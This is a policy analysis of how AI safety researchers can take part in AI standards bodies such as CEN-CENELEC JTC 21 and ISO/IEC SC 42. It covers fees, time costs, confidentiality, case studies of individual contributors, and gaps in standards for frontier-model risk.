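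Charities in the US should ask for a fee waiver, even though the AI committee hasn't published a waiver policy. INCITS's *DPP Membership Fees*, which covers a different committee, lists a fee of $2,500 for academic bodies and non-governmental organisations and $8,500 for government bodies and large companies. Any organisation can request a full or partial waiver in writing. The AI committee may have other terms, but the same secretariat already handles such requests.

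NBN, the Belgian standards body, charges €640 a year for a first committee and €530 for each further one, before VAT, and lowers the price as the year goes on. Published fees range from nothing to about €2,000, which is a lot for a student but fairly little for an institute.

### Taking part without a seat

Public comment is the cheapest way to take part. BSI's *How to get involved with standards* invites people to comment on draft standards and on proposals for new ones. Commenting on a proposal is probably the better use of an outsider's time, because the scope isn't settled yet. Drafts offer more text to correct but less room to add a subject. In spring 2026, NEN's list of drafts open for comment included a European standard on evaluating the accuracy of computer vision systems, open until 11 May. A researcher could spend a weekend testing their interest in the work by reading one such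 draft and proposing exact replacement wording for two or three clauses.

A European stakeholder organisation gives more access. ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardization, has experts in JTC 21's working groups and has invited other civil society organisations to join them. It says that industry sends the vast majority of the experts who draft AI standards and that civil society sends few. ANEC has an interest in saying so, and it wrote this before the EU adopted the AI Act, but its account suggests that a capable volunteer would be welcome. However, none of the four recognised organisations exists to deal with biological attacks or loss of control, so a researcher would have to present frontier risk as, say, a consumer safety issue, and would spend much of their time on discrimination, privacy and transparency.

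An organisation with liaison status can send comments and experts to a committee but can't vote. Only organisations can hold this status, so an individual researcher would have to persuade one that has it to nominate them, and joining a national committee is usually simpler. Liaison status may suit an international research network with no obvious home country.

Some outside groups influence standards by producing work that committees can use. MLCommons, a non-profit consortium that builds AI benchmarks, reports that two standards in the ISO/IEC 42119 series on AI testing cite its benchmarks as examples. It also contributes to the standard on benchmarking and red teaming for generative AI. Researchers can join its working group on AI risk and reliability without going through ISO's procedures. Being cited as an example doesn't oblige anyone to use a benchmark, and MLCommons also had to attend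 SC 42's meetings. But a researcher who is better at designing tests than at negotiating might achieve more in the working group than on a committee.

The AI Standards Lab, which writes text for committees, has also taken volunteers. Its advertisement for *Research Volunteers* lists 2 to 5 hours a week for reviewing contributions already in progress, and 5 to 10 for writing or co-writing a new one. Authors need basic knowledge of AI and of safety or quality engineering, but they don't have to be experts in the literature they are converting. The Lab also presents the work as a way to join a formal standards body later, which seems realistic because volunteers practise writing the kind of text that committees use. However, reviewing text doesn't show them how other experts will react to it in a meeting, and it is less clear whether BSI would count the work as "previous standards-making experience".

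### A year's time and money

The illustrative budget below assumes that a German charity employs the researcher, that a full-time year is 1,800 hours and costs the charity €80,000, and that each trip costs €1,500. It uses DIN's basic fee.

| Item | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, drafting and online meetings | 6 hours × 46 weeks | 276 hours |
| Meetings abroad | 3 trips × 4 days × 8 hours | 96 hours |
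| Total time | 276 + 96 | 372 hours, about a fifth of a year |
| Cost of that time | 372 ÷ 1,800 × €80,000 | about €16,500 |
| Committee fee | €1,320 plus 7% VAT | about €1,400 |
| Travel | 3 × €1,500 | €4,500 |
| Total cost | | about €22,400 |

The researcher's time makes up almost three-quarters of the total cost, and the fee only about 6%. A fee waiver therefore matters most to researchers who pay their own costs. For an employer, the larger concern is whether it can spare a researcher one day a week for several years.

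Travel is the most uncertain part of this example. SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, advertised in 2026 for a full-time Standards Researcher who would make 2 to 6 trips a year. That range comes from an AI-written summary on a jobs board, so it is only rough. With two trips, the example falls to 340 hours and about €19,500. With six, it rises to about €31,200 and 468 hours, which is a quarter of the researcher's year.

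National bodies sometimes give much lower estimates. AFNOR says in an undated brochure that writing a standard takes each person about a day a month for 18 months, or 96 hours a year, roughly a quarter of the total above. The brochure is meant to attract participants, and an average includes people who attend and say little. The estimate could still be accurate for someone who stays on the national committee and follows one draft. For an expert who writes clauses, answers comments and travels, 372 hours a year seems more realistic, and the months before an enquiry will probably be much busier than the rest.

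Volunteering with the AI Standards Lab can also take a lot of time. Over 46 weeks, reviewing for 2 hours a week takes 92 hours, while writing for 10 hours a week takes 460, which is more than the committee seat in the example.

Several schemes help cover the cost. StandICT.eu, an EU-funded programme, gives fellowships to European specialists who work on digital standards. It awards them through open calls, so a researcher can't rely on one as regular income. The UK government contributed to experts' travel costs in 2019–20 and helped consumer and public interest groups attend committee meetings, according to BSI's *BEIS year end report 2019-20*. Applicants can ask BSI whether similar support still exists. Engineers Ireland's *Take your seat at the global table and receive your due* describes a €25,000 fund that lets members attend one international meeting at no cost. One meeting is enough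 for members to find out whether the work suits them, but they would need other funding to keep attending, as working groups need them to.

Most people would realistically need an employer to fund their participation. BSI calls the role of UK Expert "pro bono" and expects experts to travel, often overnight. An academic whose department gives no credit for standards work would have to do it on top of a normal job. A salaried post like SaferAI's avoids this problem, but only a few people can have one.

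### Skills and conflicts of interest

Most of the skills that committees ask for are not research skills. BSI's list of essentials includes relevant knowledge, but also influencing others, building consensus, listening attentively, meeting deadlines, patience and a willingness to compromise. For a UK Expert it adds diplomacy and the ability to think on one's feet. Some excellent researchers would be bad at this. A person who treats every weak clause as a betrayal will soon lose allies, whom they need because committees decide by consensus.

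SaferAI's post is closer to that of a negotiator who can also write. The researcher would draft and revise documents for ISO/IEC, CEN-CENELEC and NIST on topics such as risk management and the evaluation of large language models. They would also argue in committee for precise and effective language, and work out how particular wording would affect companies and regulators in practice. SaferAI wants them to represent an "independent, mission-driven perspective". This conflicts slightly with BSI's request for flexibility, so the researcher has to decide in advance which parts of a clause they can give up. They might agree to drop the name of a particular testing method, for example, but not the requirement to test before release.

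BSI expects members to tell their committee about conflicts of interest. A developer's employee has an obvious conflict when a clause would delay the company's next model. Safety researchers can have conflicts too. A consultant may earn money from audits that a clause would require, and a charity may have promised its funder a particular result. Researchers will probably be more persuasive if they disclose such conflicts at the start than if a rival brings them up later.

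A nominating organisation can also limit what a member says. BSI expects nominated members to keep in touch with the organisation, take briefs from it and report back after meetings. Professional bodies may have their own rules. The *External Representation Policy* (2023) of BCS, the UK's chartered institute for IT, requires members to get approval from one of its boards before they represent BCS on technical standards. Members without approval may still advise in a personal capacity if they make clear that the views are their own. A researcher who disagrees with their nominating organisation about frontier risk should resolve this before the first meeting or apply as an individual.

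### Confidentiality for people who normally publish

An academic may mind the secrecy more than the fee. BSI (2018) allowed committee members to say that a meeting had taken place, but not what anyone discussed there. Members could not give quotes about their committee or a standard they had helped develop. They also needed the press office's approval to publish articles as committee members. BSI has since issued a newer policy, so applicants should read the current terms before joining.

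The most direct drawback is a gap in the researcher's publication record. By the estimate above, a researcher could spend more than 1,000 hours on a standard over three years and have nothing to cite until it is published. Even then, they can't easily show which clauses they wrote. Under the 2018 policy, BSI owns the copyright in the text that a committee creates. DIN has its experts sign over the rights to use the text, although they remain its authors under German law. Registered BSI members may use a special logo to advertise their membership, which helps a little on a CV but is unlikely to impress a hiring committee that counts papers.

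Researchers also give up some freedom to criticise. A member who thinks a working group has severely weakened a testing requirement can't write a blog post about it, even if public pressure might bring the requirement back. Joining could therefore make people whose influence comes mainly from public writing less effective on the subject they know best.

The rules cover only the committee's work, so a researcher can publish a testing method first, under their own name, and then offer it to the working group. Publishing first lets colleagues check the method, and the researcher has a paper whatever the committee decides. The researcher needs to keep the right to reuse the text, because many journals take over the copyright in what they publish, and BSI requires members to own what they contribute or have the owner's consent. Keeping dated notes of their own ideas also helps, because a researcher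 who later publishes on the same topic may otherwise find it hard to show that nothing in the paper came from a confidential draft.

Employers and funders can also have trouble finding out what a researcher did on a committee, though less than the public does. BSI's *A standard for standards* (2021), its rulebook for committees, has a clause on disclosing documents to nominating organisations and employers, so a charity that nominates a researcher can probably learn more about the work than the public can. A foundation that only pays the salary may have to accept a report of meetings attended and hours worked, without learning which sentences the researcher changed. The funder and the researcher should agree before the grant starts on what the researcher will be able to report.

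## What have safety researchers done once inside?

Researchers on a committee change a draft mainly by submitting comments. In each comment, they identify a clause, explain what is wrong with it and propose replacement text. The group then accepts, amends or rejects the proposal.

### How a group handles a thousand comments

The enquiry on EN 18286, the quality management standard, closed in January 2026 with 1,288 comments, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). The project editor drafted responses, and people who disagreed with one could ask the group to reconsider it. The group reserved five days in London that March for these requests. Discussing all 1,288 comments in five eight-hour days would have left less than two minutes for each, so the editor's response probably settles most of them. A researcher who disagrees with a response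 has to object before the deadline.

Experts can have little time to object to an editor's responses to their comments. For the draft on logging, transparency and human oversight, the responses went out in December 2025, objections were due by 4 January, and the group met on 7 and 9 January. A researcher who was away over New Year could easily have missed the chance to defend a comment. For the companion draft on accuracy and robustness, objections were due by 27 January and the first meeting was the next day.

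EN 18286 also failed its enquiry vote, because too few countries supported it and they represented too small a share of the population. The failure may have helped the people who had commented, because a positive result would have let JTC 21 skip the formal vote and leave their comments for the next edition.

### An invented comment on misuse

The clause and comment below are invented, but they borrow terms from the draft of EN 18228, the European risk management standard, that went to enquiry in May 2026. Suppose a draft tells providers that they "should consider severe misuse". A researcher worried about biological attacks could submit this comment:

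| Part of the comment | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Clause | Misuse, first sentence |
| Current text | "The provider should consider severe misuse of the AI system." |
| Defect | "Should" only recommends. The draft doesn't define "severe", and an auditor can't check whether a provider has "considered" something. |
| Proposed text | "The provider shall identify each reasonably foreseeable misuse of the AI system that can cause death or serious harm to health. Before release, the provider shall test the system for each such misuse with the risk control measures in place, and shall record the method, the results and the decision on residual risk in the risk management file." |

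A researcher who uses terms the draft already defines has less to argue about. *AI Risk Management*, a preview of the real draft from iTeh, a company that sells standards, defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" and includes a note that such misuse can be intentional, so the researcher doesn't have to persuade anyone that deliberate attacks count. The words about death and serious harm to health follow the draft's definition of a serious incident, which comes from the AI Act.

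The proposal would still meet resistance. A small company's representative might object to the word "each", because an auditor can always think of a misuse the company hasn't listed. A developer might say that few specialists can test whether a model helps with weapons, and that a file describing successful attempts is dangerous. Another expert could argue that the tests aren't ready, because the draft's definition of "state of the art" doesn't necessarily include research still at an experimental stage.

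The group might compromise on this text, which is also invented: "The provider shall use a documented method to identify reasonably foreseeable misuse that can cause death or serious harm to health. Where a generally acknowledged test method exists, the provider shall test the system for that misuse before release and record the results. Where none exists, the provider shall record why it reached that conclusion and what other evidence it relied on." The group could also agree to let providers put sensitive results in a separate file with restricted access.

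The researcher gives up a lot in this compromise. A provider can claim that no acknowledged test exists, and for the newest dangers this will often be true. But an auditor can now ask to see how the provider looked for misuse, what any tests found, and why it did not test for some kinds of misuse, none of which the original sentence required. The clause is still a process requirement, because no test result would forbid a release.

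### How to tell whether a researcher had influence

Holding a committee role doesn't show that a person changed anything. To credit a researcher with reducing risk through a standard, one would need to know that they used their role to propose specific text, that the group adopted it and kept it until publication, and that a developer acted differently as a result. Even then, someone else might have proposed the same text.

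Outsiders can usually check what role a researcher held on a committee, but not what they contributed. Comments on working drafts are confidential. Anyone can buy an enquiry draft, but the preview of EN 18228 credits it to JTC 21 as a whole and names no individual authors. Evidence of how the standard affects developers will take longer, because EN 18228 isn't finished. iTeh lists a publication date of 30 March 2027. Some companies may prepare by reading the draft, but following it doesn't yet give them a presumption of conformity.

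The public texts show that the wording changed. In February 2026, ETUC described the risk management standard as covering effects on "individuals, organisations, markets and society at large". The scope of the May draft mentions risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, but not markets or society. Somebody presumably asked for that change, but an outsider can't tell who, or whether any safety researcher opposed it.

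### Koen Holtman and the AI Standards Lab

Koen Holtman, a Dutch expert on JTC 21, worked on the risk management standard from inside and outside the committee. In March 2023, he led a pilot at AI Safety Camp, a programme in which volunteers try out safety research. The pilot grew into the AI Standards Lab.

Holtman's best-documented contribution to JTC 21 is a style guide. In spring 2024, the working group planned to attach a "Risk Catalogue" to the standard, listing sources of AI risk, the harms they might cause and possible countermeasures. ETUC's newsletter of May 2024 reported that Holtman had written a guide to help newcomers prepare contributions to the catalogue. He designed it so that committee experts could share it freely with outsiders, who could then write text together and submit it through an expert they knew on the committee.

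This worked within the confidentiality rules, because an outsider who can't read the working draft can still describe a risk in the right format. One committee member can also bring in the work of several researchers, so counting the safety researchers on JTC 21 may understate how much safety text the committee received.

The Lab's main public product is a catalogue of risks from general-purpose AI, *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024). Holtman is one of its six authors. The catalogue lists things that can go wrong and measures for dealing with them, across training data, model evaluations, attacks, release and monitoring. It also covers subjects closer to frontier risk, such as deception by AI systems, self-proliferation (a system spreading copies of itself), cyberattacks and weapons.

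Each entry has a type, a title and a short description. For example, one measure is to document how a developer collected, labelled and maintained its data, so that people know the limits of a dataset before they use it. The descriptions explain what a measure is but deliberately leave out when a developer should use it, so experts who disagree about what to require can still accept the same description. The working group then has to write the requirement. In the invented example above, the Lab's catalogue could help a provider find possible misuse and ways to test for it, but somebody on the committee would still have to persuade the others to accept "shall test".

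Gipiškis and colleagues label some measures "experimental" because researchers don't yet know their drawbacks well or still consider them to be in development. An opponent could use this label to argue that a measure falls outside the state of the art and that the standard shouldn't require it. Gipiškis and colleagues argue that knowledge of the sources of risk already belongs to the state of the art, even where the remedies don't. A researcher may therefore find it easier to add a risk to a checklist than to make its countermeasure a requirement.

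They also placed the catalogue's text in the public domain, so a committee can copy or change it without giving credit. This removes an obstacle to adoption but makes the Lab's influence harder to trace.

It is unclear what JTC 21 did with the Lab's work. ETUC reported in its June 2025 newsletter that the group was still working on the risk catalogue. By December, ETUC was reporting that the group had set aside earlier contributions to the catalogue to finish the main standard sooner, and planned a separate project for them in 2026. ETUC didn't name the contributors. The contributions probably included some of the Lab's text, since the Lab set out to write risk checklists for JTC 21, but other people supplied material too. In 2024, the group was also using PLOT4ai, a library of threats that the privacy engineer Isabel Barberá designed.

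The May 2026 draft of EN 18228 has an annex with examples of hazards and the harms they can lead to. The annex takes up about five of the draft's 71 pages, while the Lab's published catalogue is more than 40 pages long. It is "informative", meaning it offers guidance but contains no requirements. It could include ideas from the Lab, but the table of contents doesn't show where the examples came from.

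The separate project still seems to be active. A Luxembourg data sheet on Portail Qualité lists an unnumbered technical report under development, "AI Risks - Check List for AI Risks Management". If the Lab's text ends up in that report, providers could find it useful, but they wouldn't have to use it to comply with EN 18228 unless the standard's requirements referred to the report.

Holtman can claim a documented role and a useful method for contributing. The Lab also published a substantial text, but there is no public evidence that JTC 21 adopted any passage from it or that a developer changed its behaviour because of one. The strategy also carries a risk. When the group needed to save time, it postponed the catalogue of dangers and kept working on the clauses the Commission had requested.

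### James Gealy and SaferAI

James Gealy, who leads standardization at the French non-profit SaferAI, has more formal responsibility for drafts than the other people discussed here. AI Standards Hub's *James Gealy* lists him as co-project leader of EN 18228 and editor of the SC 42 specification on benchmarking and red teaming of language models. He also leads a preliminary SC 42 item on the safety of AI models, systems and applications, according to Z/Yen's podcast interview *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models* (May 2026). He has contributed to the reporting framework for the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative in which AI developers describe their own practices.

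Before this work, Gealy spent 15 years testing and operating spacecraft at Northrop Grumman and Airbus. His OECD profile, *James Gealy*, mentions the testing and launch of spacecraft that resupplied the International Space Station. Z/Yen presents the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster as an inspiration for his approach to risk and quality. Ze Shen Chin, who helped found the AI Standards Lab and co-wrote its catalogue, also came from engineering. He was a reservoir engineer in the oil and gas industry for over a decade, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Chin Ze Shen*.

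This background probably helps, because the EN 18228 draft takes its definitions of "hazard", "risk" and "residual risk" from an international guide to product safety, and "risk management file" from the standard on risk management for medical devices. A safety engineer will recognise these terms, but a machine learning researcher may have to learn them before making a persuasive comment. Two people are too few to establish a pattern, but organisations that want to fund committee members could look for engineers as well as AI researchers.

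A project leader has real power over a standard's text. In late 2025, the group writing EN 18228 dealt with more than 400 requests to reconsider how it had handled comments. ETUC's newsletter of November 2025 describes the group working clause by clause, with the definitions and the requirements for the risk management system already done. Whoever drafts the answers to such requests sets the default, and anyone who disagrees has to ask the group to change it. For example, if the proposed answer keeps a testing requirement, opponents have to ask the group to remove it.

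Project editors can also explain a draft to people outside the committee. In April 2025, the editors of the risk management standard presented its structure to selected civil society organisations at an online workshop, where participants could respond. ETUC doesn't name the editors who spoke. Such a meeting lets outside safety researchers say what they think is missing, although they have to do so without seeing the full working text.

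Gealy shares the leadership of the EN 18228 project, and the group had to agree on the draft, so the text isn't his alone. CEN-CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act* reports that trade unions also worked on it, so a clause on consulting affected people, for instance, could have come from them. The draft isn't reliable evidence of Gealy's views either, because a project leader may have to write down a compromise that they argued against. It requires providers to set their own criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify the levels, and nothing public shows whether he wanted it to go further.

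An editor must also work within the scope that national bodies approve. BSI's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8 Artificial intelligence*, the original proposal for the testing specification, ruled out numerical details such as a minimum number of test prompts. An editor who wanted such a minimum would first have to persuade the group to change the plan.

The project's emphasis may have shifted since then. In the proposal, red teaming was one of the key approaches, and benchmarking, which scores a system against a fixed target, was complementary. MLCommons, which is contributing to the same specification, now describes it mainly as guidance on what makes a benchmark useful, but also mentions red teaming. The public descriptions don't show whether this difference reflects Gealy's editing, the contributions of MLCommons or other experts, or simply MLCommons's interest in benchmarks.

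Safety researchers can also influence a standard without editing it. The proposal cites joint testing exercises by government AI safety institutes, a red teaming guide from Japan's institute, and open-source testing tools. People at those institutes had influenced how the proposal described good practice before the working group wrote its specification. Because the proposal names its sources, their influence is easier to trace than an editor's.

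SaferAI's research could reach the standards through Gealy. In the interview, he discusses the organisation's models of how frontier AI could make cyberattacks worse, and the limits of benchmarks. Knowing this work makes him well placed to notice when a testing clause would miss a serious danger. But Z/Yen's description of the interview doesn't identify a clause that the research changed, and he would have little freedom to discuss one still in a working draft.

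His roles are still stronger evidence than attendance, because they show that other experts trust an employee of an AI risk organisation to manage their text. In 2019, Cihon could only hope for this. SaferAI staff also attended JTC 21's November 2025 meeting in Copenhagen as members of national delegations, so the organisation used the ordinary national route and didn't need special status.

### The Berkeley risk profile

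Anthony (Tony) Barrett and his colleagues at UC Berkeley adapted published standards to the most capable AI models, for which existing guidance on AI risk was too general. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) draws on the US AI Risk Management Framework from NIST and ISO/IEC 23894, the international guidance on AI risk management. A "profile" keeps the structure of a general text and adds advice for a particular technology. This one covers ways to identify, analyse and reduce the risks of general-purpose models, including frontier models.

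The profile could reach developers without going through a committee. A company that already uses NIST's framework could apply the profile's extra advice without waiting for a vote, and Barrett and colleagues didn't have to weaken their recommendations to win over sceptical countries. But the profile is voluntary and gives no presumption of conformity.

While recruiting in the winter of 2023–24, the AI Standards Lab said that it planned to convert relevant sections of the profile's first version into contributions to the European standards committee JTC 21. This division of labour is sensible because the Berkeley researchers know the risks and the Lab knows how committees want text written. But the plan isn't evidence that the Lab submitted any particular section, let alone that the committee accepted it.

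Any text that the Lab did convert may have met the same delay as the risk catalogue. The profile might also have influenced a clause without leaving recognisable wording, because an expert can restate its ideas in new words. The profile clearly draws on standards, but there seems to be no public evidence on whether it has influenced them.

The profile builds on ISO/IEC 23894, which JTC 21 has adopted as a European standard. However, ISO/IEC 23894 is guidance, while EN 18228 has to support a legal duty and sets requirements. To bring a recommendation from the profile into EN 18228, a researcher has to turn it into something a provider can show it has done, and people who liked it as advice may oppose making it a requirement.

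### A newcomer from outside AI safety

The clearest account of a newcomer changing a draft comes from Eva Marečková, a consultant who helps small and medium-sized companies use AI and doesn't work on frontier risk. Her 2026 account for StandICT.eu, which gave her a fellowship, describes her first months in a JTC 21 working group.

Ten days after she gained access to the working documents, a definition she had proposed appeared in the official minutes. She writes that the group had examined it on its merits and included it in a resolution of open issues on a draft standard. Seven weeks later, seven of her comments on the same draft were on the record of its European enquiry. She and another Czech expert had combined their comments in one table, which the Czech standards body accepted without changes.

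For each comment, she described an anonymised case from her own work, explained how the draft would cause problems in that case, and proposed replacement text. A safety researcher could do the same with an evaluation that failed to find a dangerous capability or a safeguard that users bypassed. Experts who are unsure whether a risk is real may take a documented failure more seriously than a general argument.

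This account supports the claim that committees can accept good text from people without seniority. Timing also mattered, because she arrived shortly before an enquiry, while the group was still resolving open issues. Someone with equally good ideas could have waited months for a similar chance. She could also ask her fellowship mentor whether she was following the procedure correctly.

However, a definition may be easier to agree on than a requirement. An unclear term causes problems for everyone, and fixing it is usually little trouble for anyone. A clause that makes developers test for biological misuse would cost some of them money and might delay a release. So her ten days are a poor guide to how quickly a safety researcher could get a demanding clause accepted.

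Her account is also self-reported. StandICT.eu has an interest in publishing its fellows' successes, and fellows who achieved less may never have written about it. She doesn't quote the definition or say whether the working group accepted any of her seven comments. The Czech body's approval only put the comments forward for consideration.

She also noticed that most comments on the draft about logging came from a few large countries. Researchers in smaller countries may therefore face less competition for their national committee's attention, though they still need support from other countries.

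### What remains unproven

The public evidence becomes thinner with each step from a person's role to a developer's conduct:

| Case | Role held | Text submitted | Text adopted | Effect on developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holtman and the Lab | Expert on JTC 21; leader of the Lab's pilot | Style guide; a public catalogue, though not a record of which parts went to JTC 21 | No passage identified | None shown |
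| Gealy | Co-leader of EN 18228; editor at SC 42 | Not public | Group drafts exist, but his share isn't public | None shown |
| Barrett and colleagues | Authors of the profile | Public profile; the Lab planned to convert parts of it | No passage identified | None shown through a standard |
| Marečková | Member of a JTC 21 working group | One definition and seven comments | Definition, by her account; outcome of the comments not reported | None shown |

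The lack of public evidence is a weaker sign of failure here than it would be in an open process, because confidentiality would hide most successes as well as most failures. An expert might also do useful work by preventing a bad change, which wouldn't show in the final text. But holding a committee role isn't proof of results either, especially when the information about these roles comes mainly from employers, funders and the researchers themselves.

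It is even harder to establish whether someone else would have done the same work. At the Copenhagen meeting, European Commission representatives attributed the delays to AI standards largely to a shortage of technical expertise, and ETUC reported that the group writing the standard on datasets needed more contributions. These accounts make it plausible that an extra competent person speeds up a draft. They are weaker evidence that a safety researcher makes the draft stricter, because the committee might need someone who can edit definitions more than someone who knows about loss of control.

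Outsiders could check some of this without breaking any rules by comparing the Lab's catalogue, public since October 2024, with the May 2026 draft of EN 18228, which anyone can buy. Matching wording would be good evidence that the Lab influenced the draft, particularly if the wording appears in no earlier source. Researchers who publish a clause before offering it to a committee make the same comparison possible, but their influence would be hard to detect if the committee adopted the idea in its own words.

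Internal records could provide more evidence. The minutes that Marečková mentions would show whether the group accepted her definition, and the tables of comments would show what happened to the other seven. The European Ombudsman has inspected documents from the European standards organisations, but the inquiry was into the Commission's oversight, not who wrote which clause. Once the standard is published, a funder who wants to know what a researcher achieved could ask the national body to see that person's comments and the group's responses, since a list of ten proposals with their outcomes would be much more informative than another biography.

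## Do the resulting standards address frontier risk?

None of the main published AI standards deals specifically with frontier risk, although some of their general advice also applies to frontier developers. SC 42 has two unfinished projects that are more relevant, one on testing generative AI and one on AI safety. An American committee has started a project on frontier risk itself.

| Text | Whom it addresses | Stage | What its clauses fix |
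|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001, management system | Any organisation that provides or uses AI | Published December 2023 | Process |
| ISO/IEC 23894, risk guidance | Any organisation that provides or uses AI | Published February 2023 | Advice on process, no requirements |
| EN 18286, quality management | Providers of high-risk systems | Published July 2026 | Process |
| EN 18228, risk management | Providers of high-risk systems | Enquiry draft, May 2026 | Process; providers choose their own limits |
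| ISO/IEC TS 42119-8, testing | Testers of text-based generative AI | Early drafting, mid-2026 | Mainly process; no numerical details planned |
| SC 42 item on AI safety | Not public | Preliminary, May 2026 | Nothing yet |
| INCITS 594202x, frontier risk | Presumably frontier developers | Announced June 2026 | Not public |

### Standards for AI in general

The dates of the two oldest texts come from Schlenoff's *The Evolving AI Landscape & NIST's AI Initiatives* (2026), a talk by the head of NIST's AI standards division. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages its AI work as a whole. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), a memo led by Oxford researchers, leaves it out of a comparison between standards and developers' safety policies because risk management is only one component of a management system. Two frontier developers could both satisfy ISO/IEC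 42001 and still disagree completely about how much danger from a model is acceptable.

ISO/IEC 23894 applies ISO 31000, the general risk management standard, to AI. A company that follows it decides how to measure likelihood and consequences, considers how several risks might combine, and reviews public information about comparable systems. This is sensible advice for a frontier developer, but such standards describe how to look for risks without listing which ones to look for, so a company could follow the guidance in good faith and still overlook the risk of biological attacks.

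A proposal for new guidance on generative AI, available from the Bureau of Indian Standards, lists ISO/IEC 23894 among the standards that leave gaps. It says that no standard defines which companies are responsible for which risks, and that making a company responsible at a stage where it has no control is inefficient. This matters for frontier risk because one company usually trains the model while many others build products on it. A company that only rents access to the model can filter what its users type, but it can't remove a dangerous capability.

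EN 18228 has the most legal significance of the unfinished texts, but only for high-risk systems. In its request for standards, the European Commission described harmonised standards as "technology-neutral and performance-based", which suggests that it wanted clauses about results. The May 2026 draft doesn't fit that description well, because two providers that set their own criteria for acceptable risk could follow the same clauses and accept very different levels of risk.

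ISO/IEC TS 42119-8 is closer to what frontier developers do, since it covers red teaming and benchmarking of generative AI. The vote on the proposal closed on 10 June 2025, according to the Institute for Standardization of Serbia's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8* page, and DIN gives the project's start date as 12 September 2025. In June 2026, ISO still listed the project at stage 20.00, the code for a newly registered project.

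The proposal that BSI published for comment treats safety as part of quality. The risks it names are false statements, toxic text, misinformation, bias and leaks of sensitive data. It also mentions "potential for misuse", so a tester could test for help with weapons or cyber attacks, but the proposal doesn't single these out. It covers only systems that take and produce text, and only attacks made through prompts, so it leaves out data poisoning, for example, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in the training data.

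The limit to text matters because a model that only answers questions can explain how to break into a network, while an agent with access to tools can try to do it. In slides from July 2026, Schlenoff states that no consensus standards for AI agents exist yet and calls governance approaches designed for predictive AI "brittle" when applied to agents. A developer could follow a finished TS 42119-8 without learning much about what its model does once it can run commands.

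SC 42's preliminary item on the safety of AI models, systems and applications has a title broad enough to cover frontier risk. But the work is still exploratory, and there seems to be no public text to judge. This could be an advantage for a safety researcher, because the scope is probably still open.

### Europe's gap for general-purpose models

The first batch of standards that JTC 21 is writing is for high-risk systems because that is what the Commission requested. *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a Council of the European Union presentation for officials from EU governments, describes the standards the same way.

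The Act classifies a system as high-risk mainly by its use. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* explains the two routes to this classification in the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026. The first covers AI that is a product, or a safety component of one, under EU laws on machinery, toys, medical devices and similar goods. The second covers listed uses such as education, hiring and border control, and depends primarily on the provider's stated purpose.

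These rules can cover modest technology, such as software that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. The draft guidelines count that software as a safety component because its failure could cause a fire or a carbon monoxide leak. A frontier model usually has no single intended purpose. The same model might summarise contracts, screen job applications and find flaws in software. If a company builds a hiring tool on the model, that tool is high-risk, and EN 18228 will help the company manage the tool's risks. But the model's ability to find flaws in software doesn't by itself make the model high-risk.

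The Act has separate duties for providers of general-purpose models. A Code of Practice spells them out, and the European Commission has endorsed it as a voluntary way to comply. The Code's Safety and Security chapter covers the kind of risk that JTC 21's drafts mostly leave out. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, relied mainly on that chapter to write its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample policy for a developer concerned about catastrophic risks. METR warns that the sample may not fully comply with the Code, but the sample suggests that the chapter is detailed enough for a developer to start writing a policy.

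The EU regulates frontier risk, but without a harmonised standard on it. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the duties for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. On 29 August it sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set covered safety, security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission didn't name the recipients, but one of its vice-presidents reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself.

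The Act allows for such a standard. Article 40, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, requires the Commission to request standards for all the high-risk requirements and, "as applicable", for the duties on general-purpose models. The phrase "as applicable" seems to give the Commission some choice, but the request must also ask for documents on the energy-efficient development of general-purpose models.

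MLex's *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* reported that the Commission was putting off standards for general-purpose models to test the Code first. There is no clear public sign that it has requested them since. Waiting has some merit because it lets the AI Office find out which parts of the Code developers understand and follow before a committee sets a standard. But it also leaves researchers who join JTC 21 to work on frontier models without a requested draft. Those who want one may do better to press for it when the Commission consults on a request than inside a working group.

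### The Oxford-led comparison

Frontier developers already have their own rules, called frontier safety frameworks, which link dangerous capabilities to evaluations and safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first ones in late 2023. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that AI developers support, argues that conventional risk management may be inadequate for the most severe risks, partly because developers have to prepare for capabilities that don't exist yet.

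Ziosi and colleagues tested how far these two traditions fit together. They compared the 2025 frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894, the ISO/IEC guide on safety in standards (Guide 51) and the risk management standard for medical devices (ISO 14971). They chose these companies because their frameworks were among the oldest and most established, not because they thought them the best. The comparison follows the usual steps of risk management:

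| Step | Stronger in the standards | Stronger in the companies' frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Organising the work | Top management is accountable, a separate body oversees it, and both have enough resources | Channels for reporting incidents; outside testing |
| Setting criteria | Criteria tied to likelihood and consequences | Capability thresholds for specific dangers |
| Finding risks | A broad search that records what nobody knows | A list of catastrophic risks to start from |
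| Analysing risks | Several methods, leading to an estimate of risk | Quick tests that trigger deeper ones |
| Deciding | A recorded decision before and after safeguards | Results tied to choices such as "do not release" |
| Reducing risks | A justified plan and a check on what risk remains | Staged release, misuse filters and other AI-specific measures |

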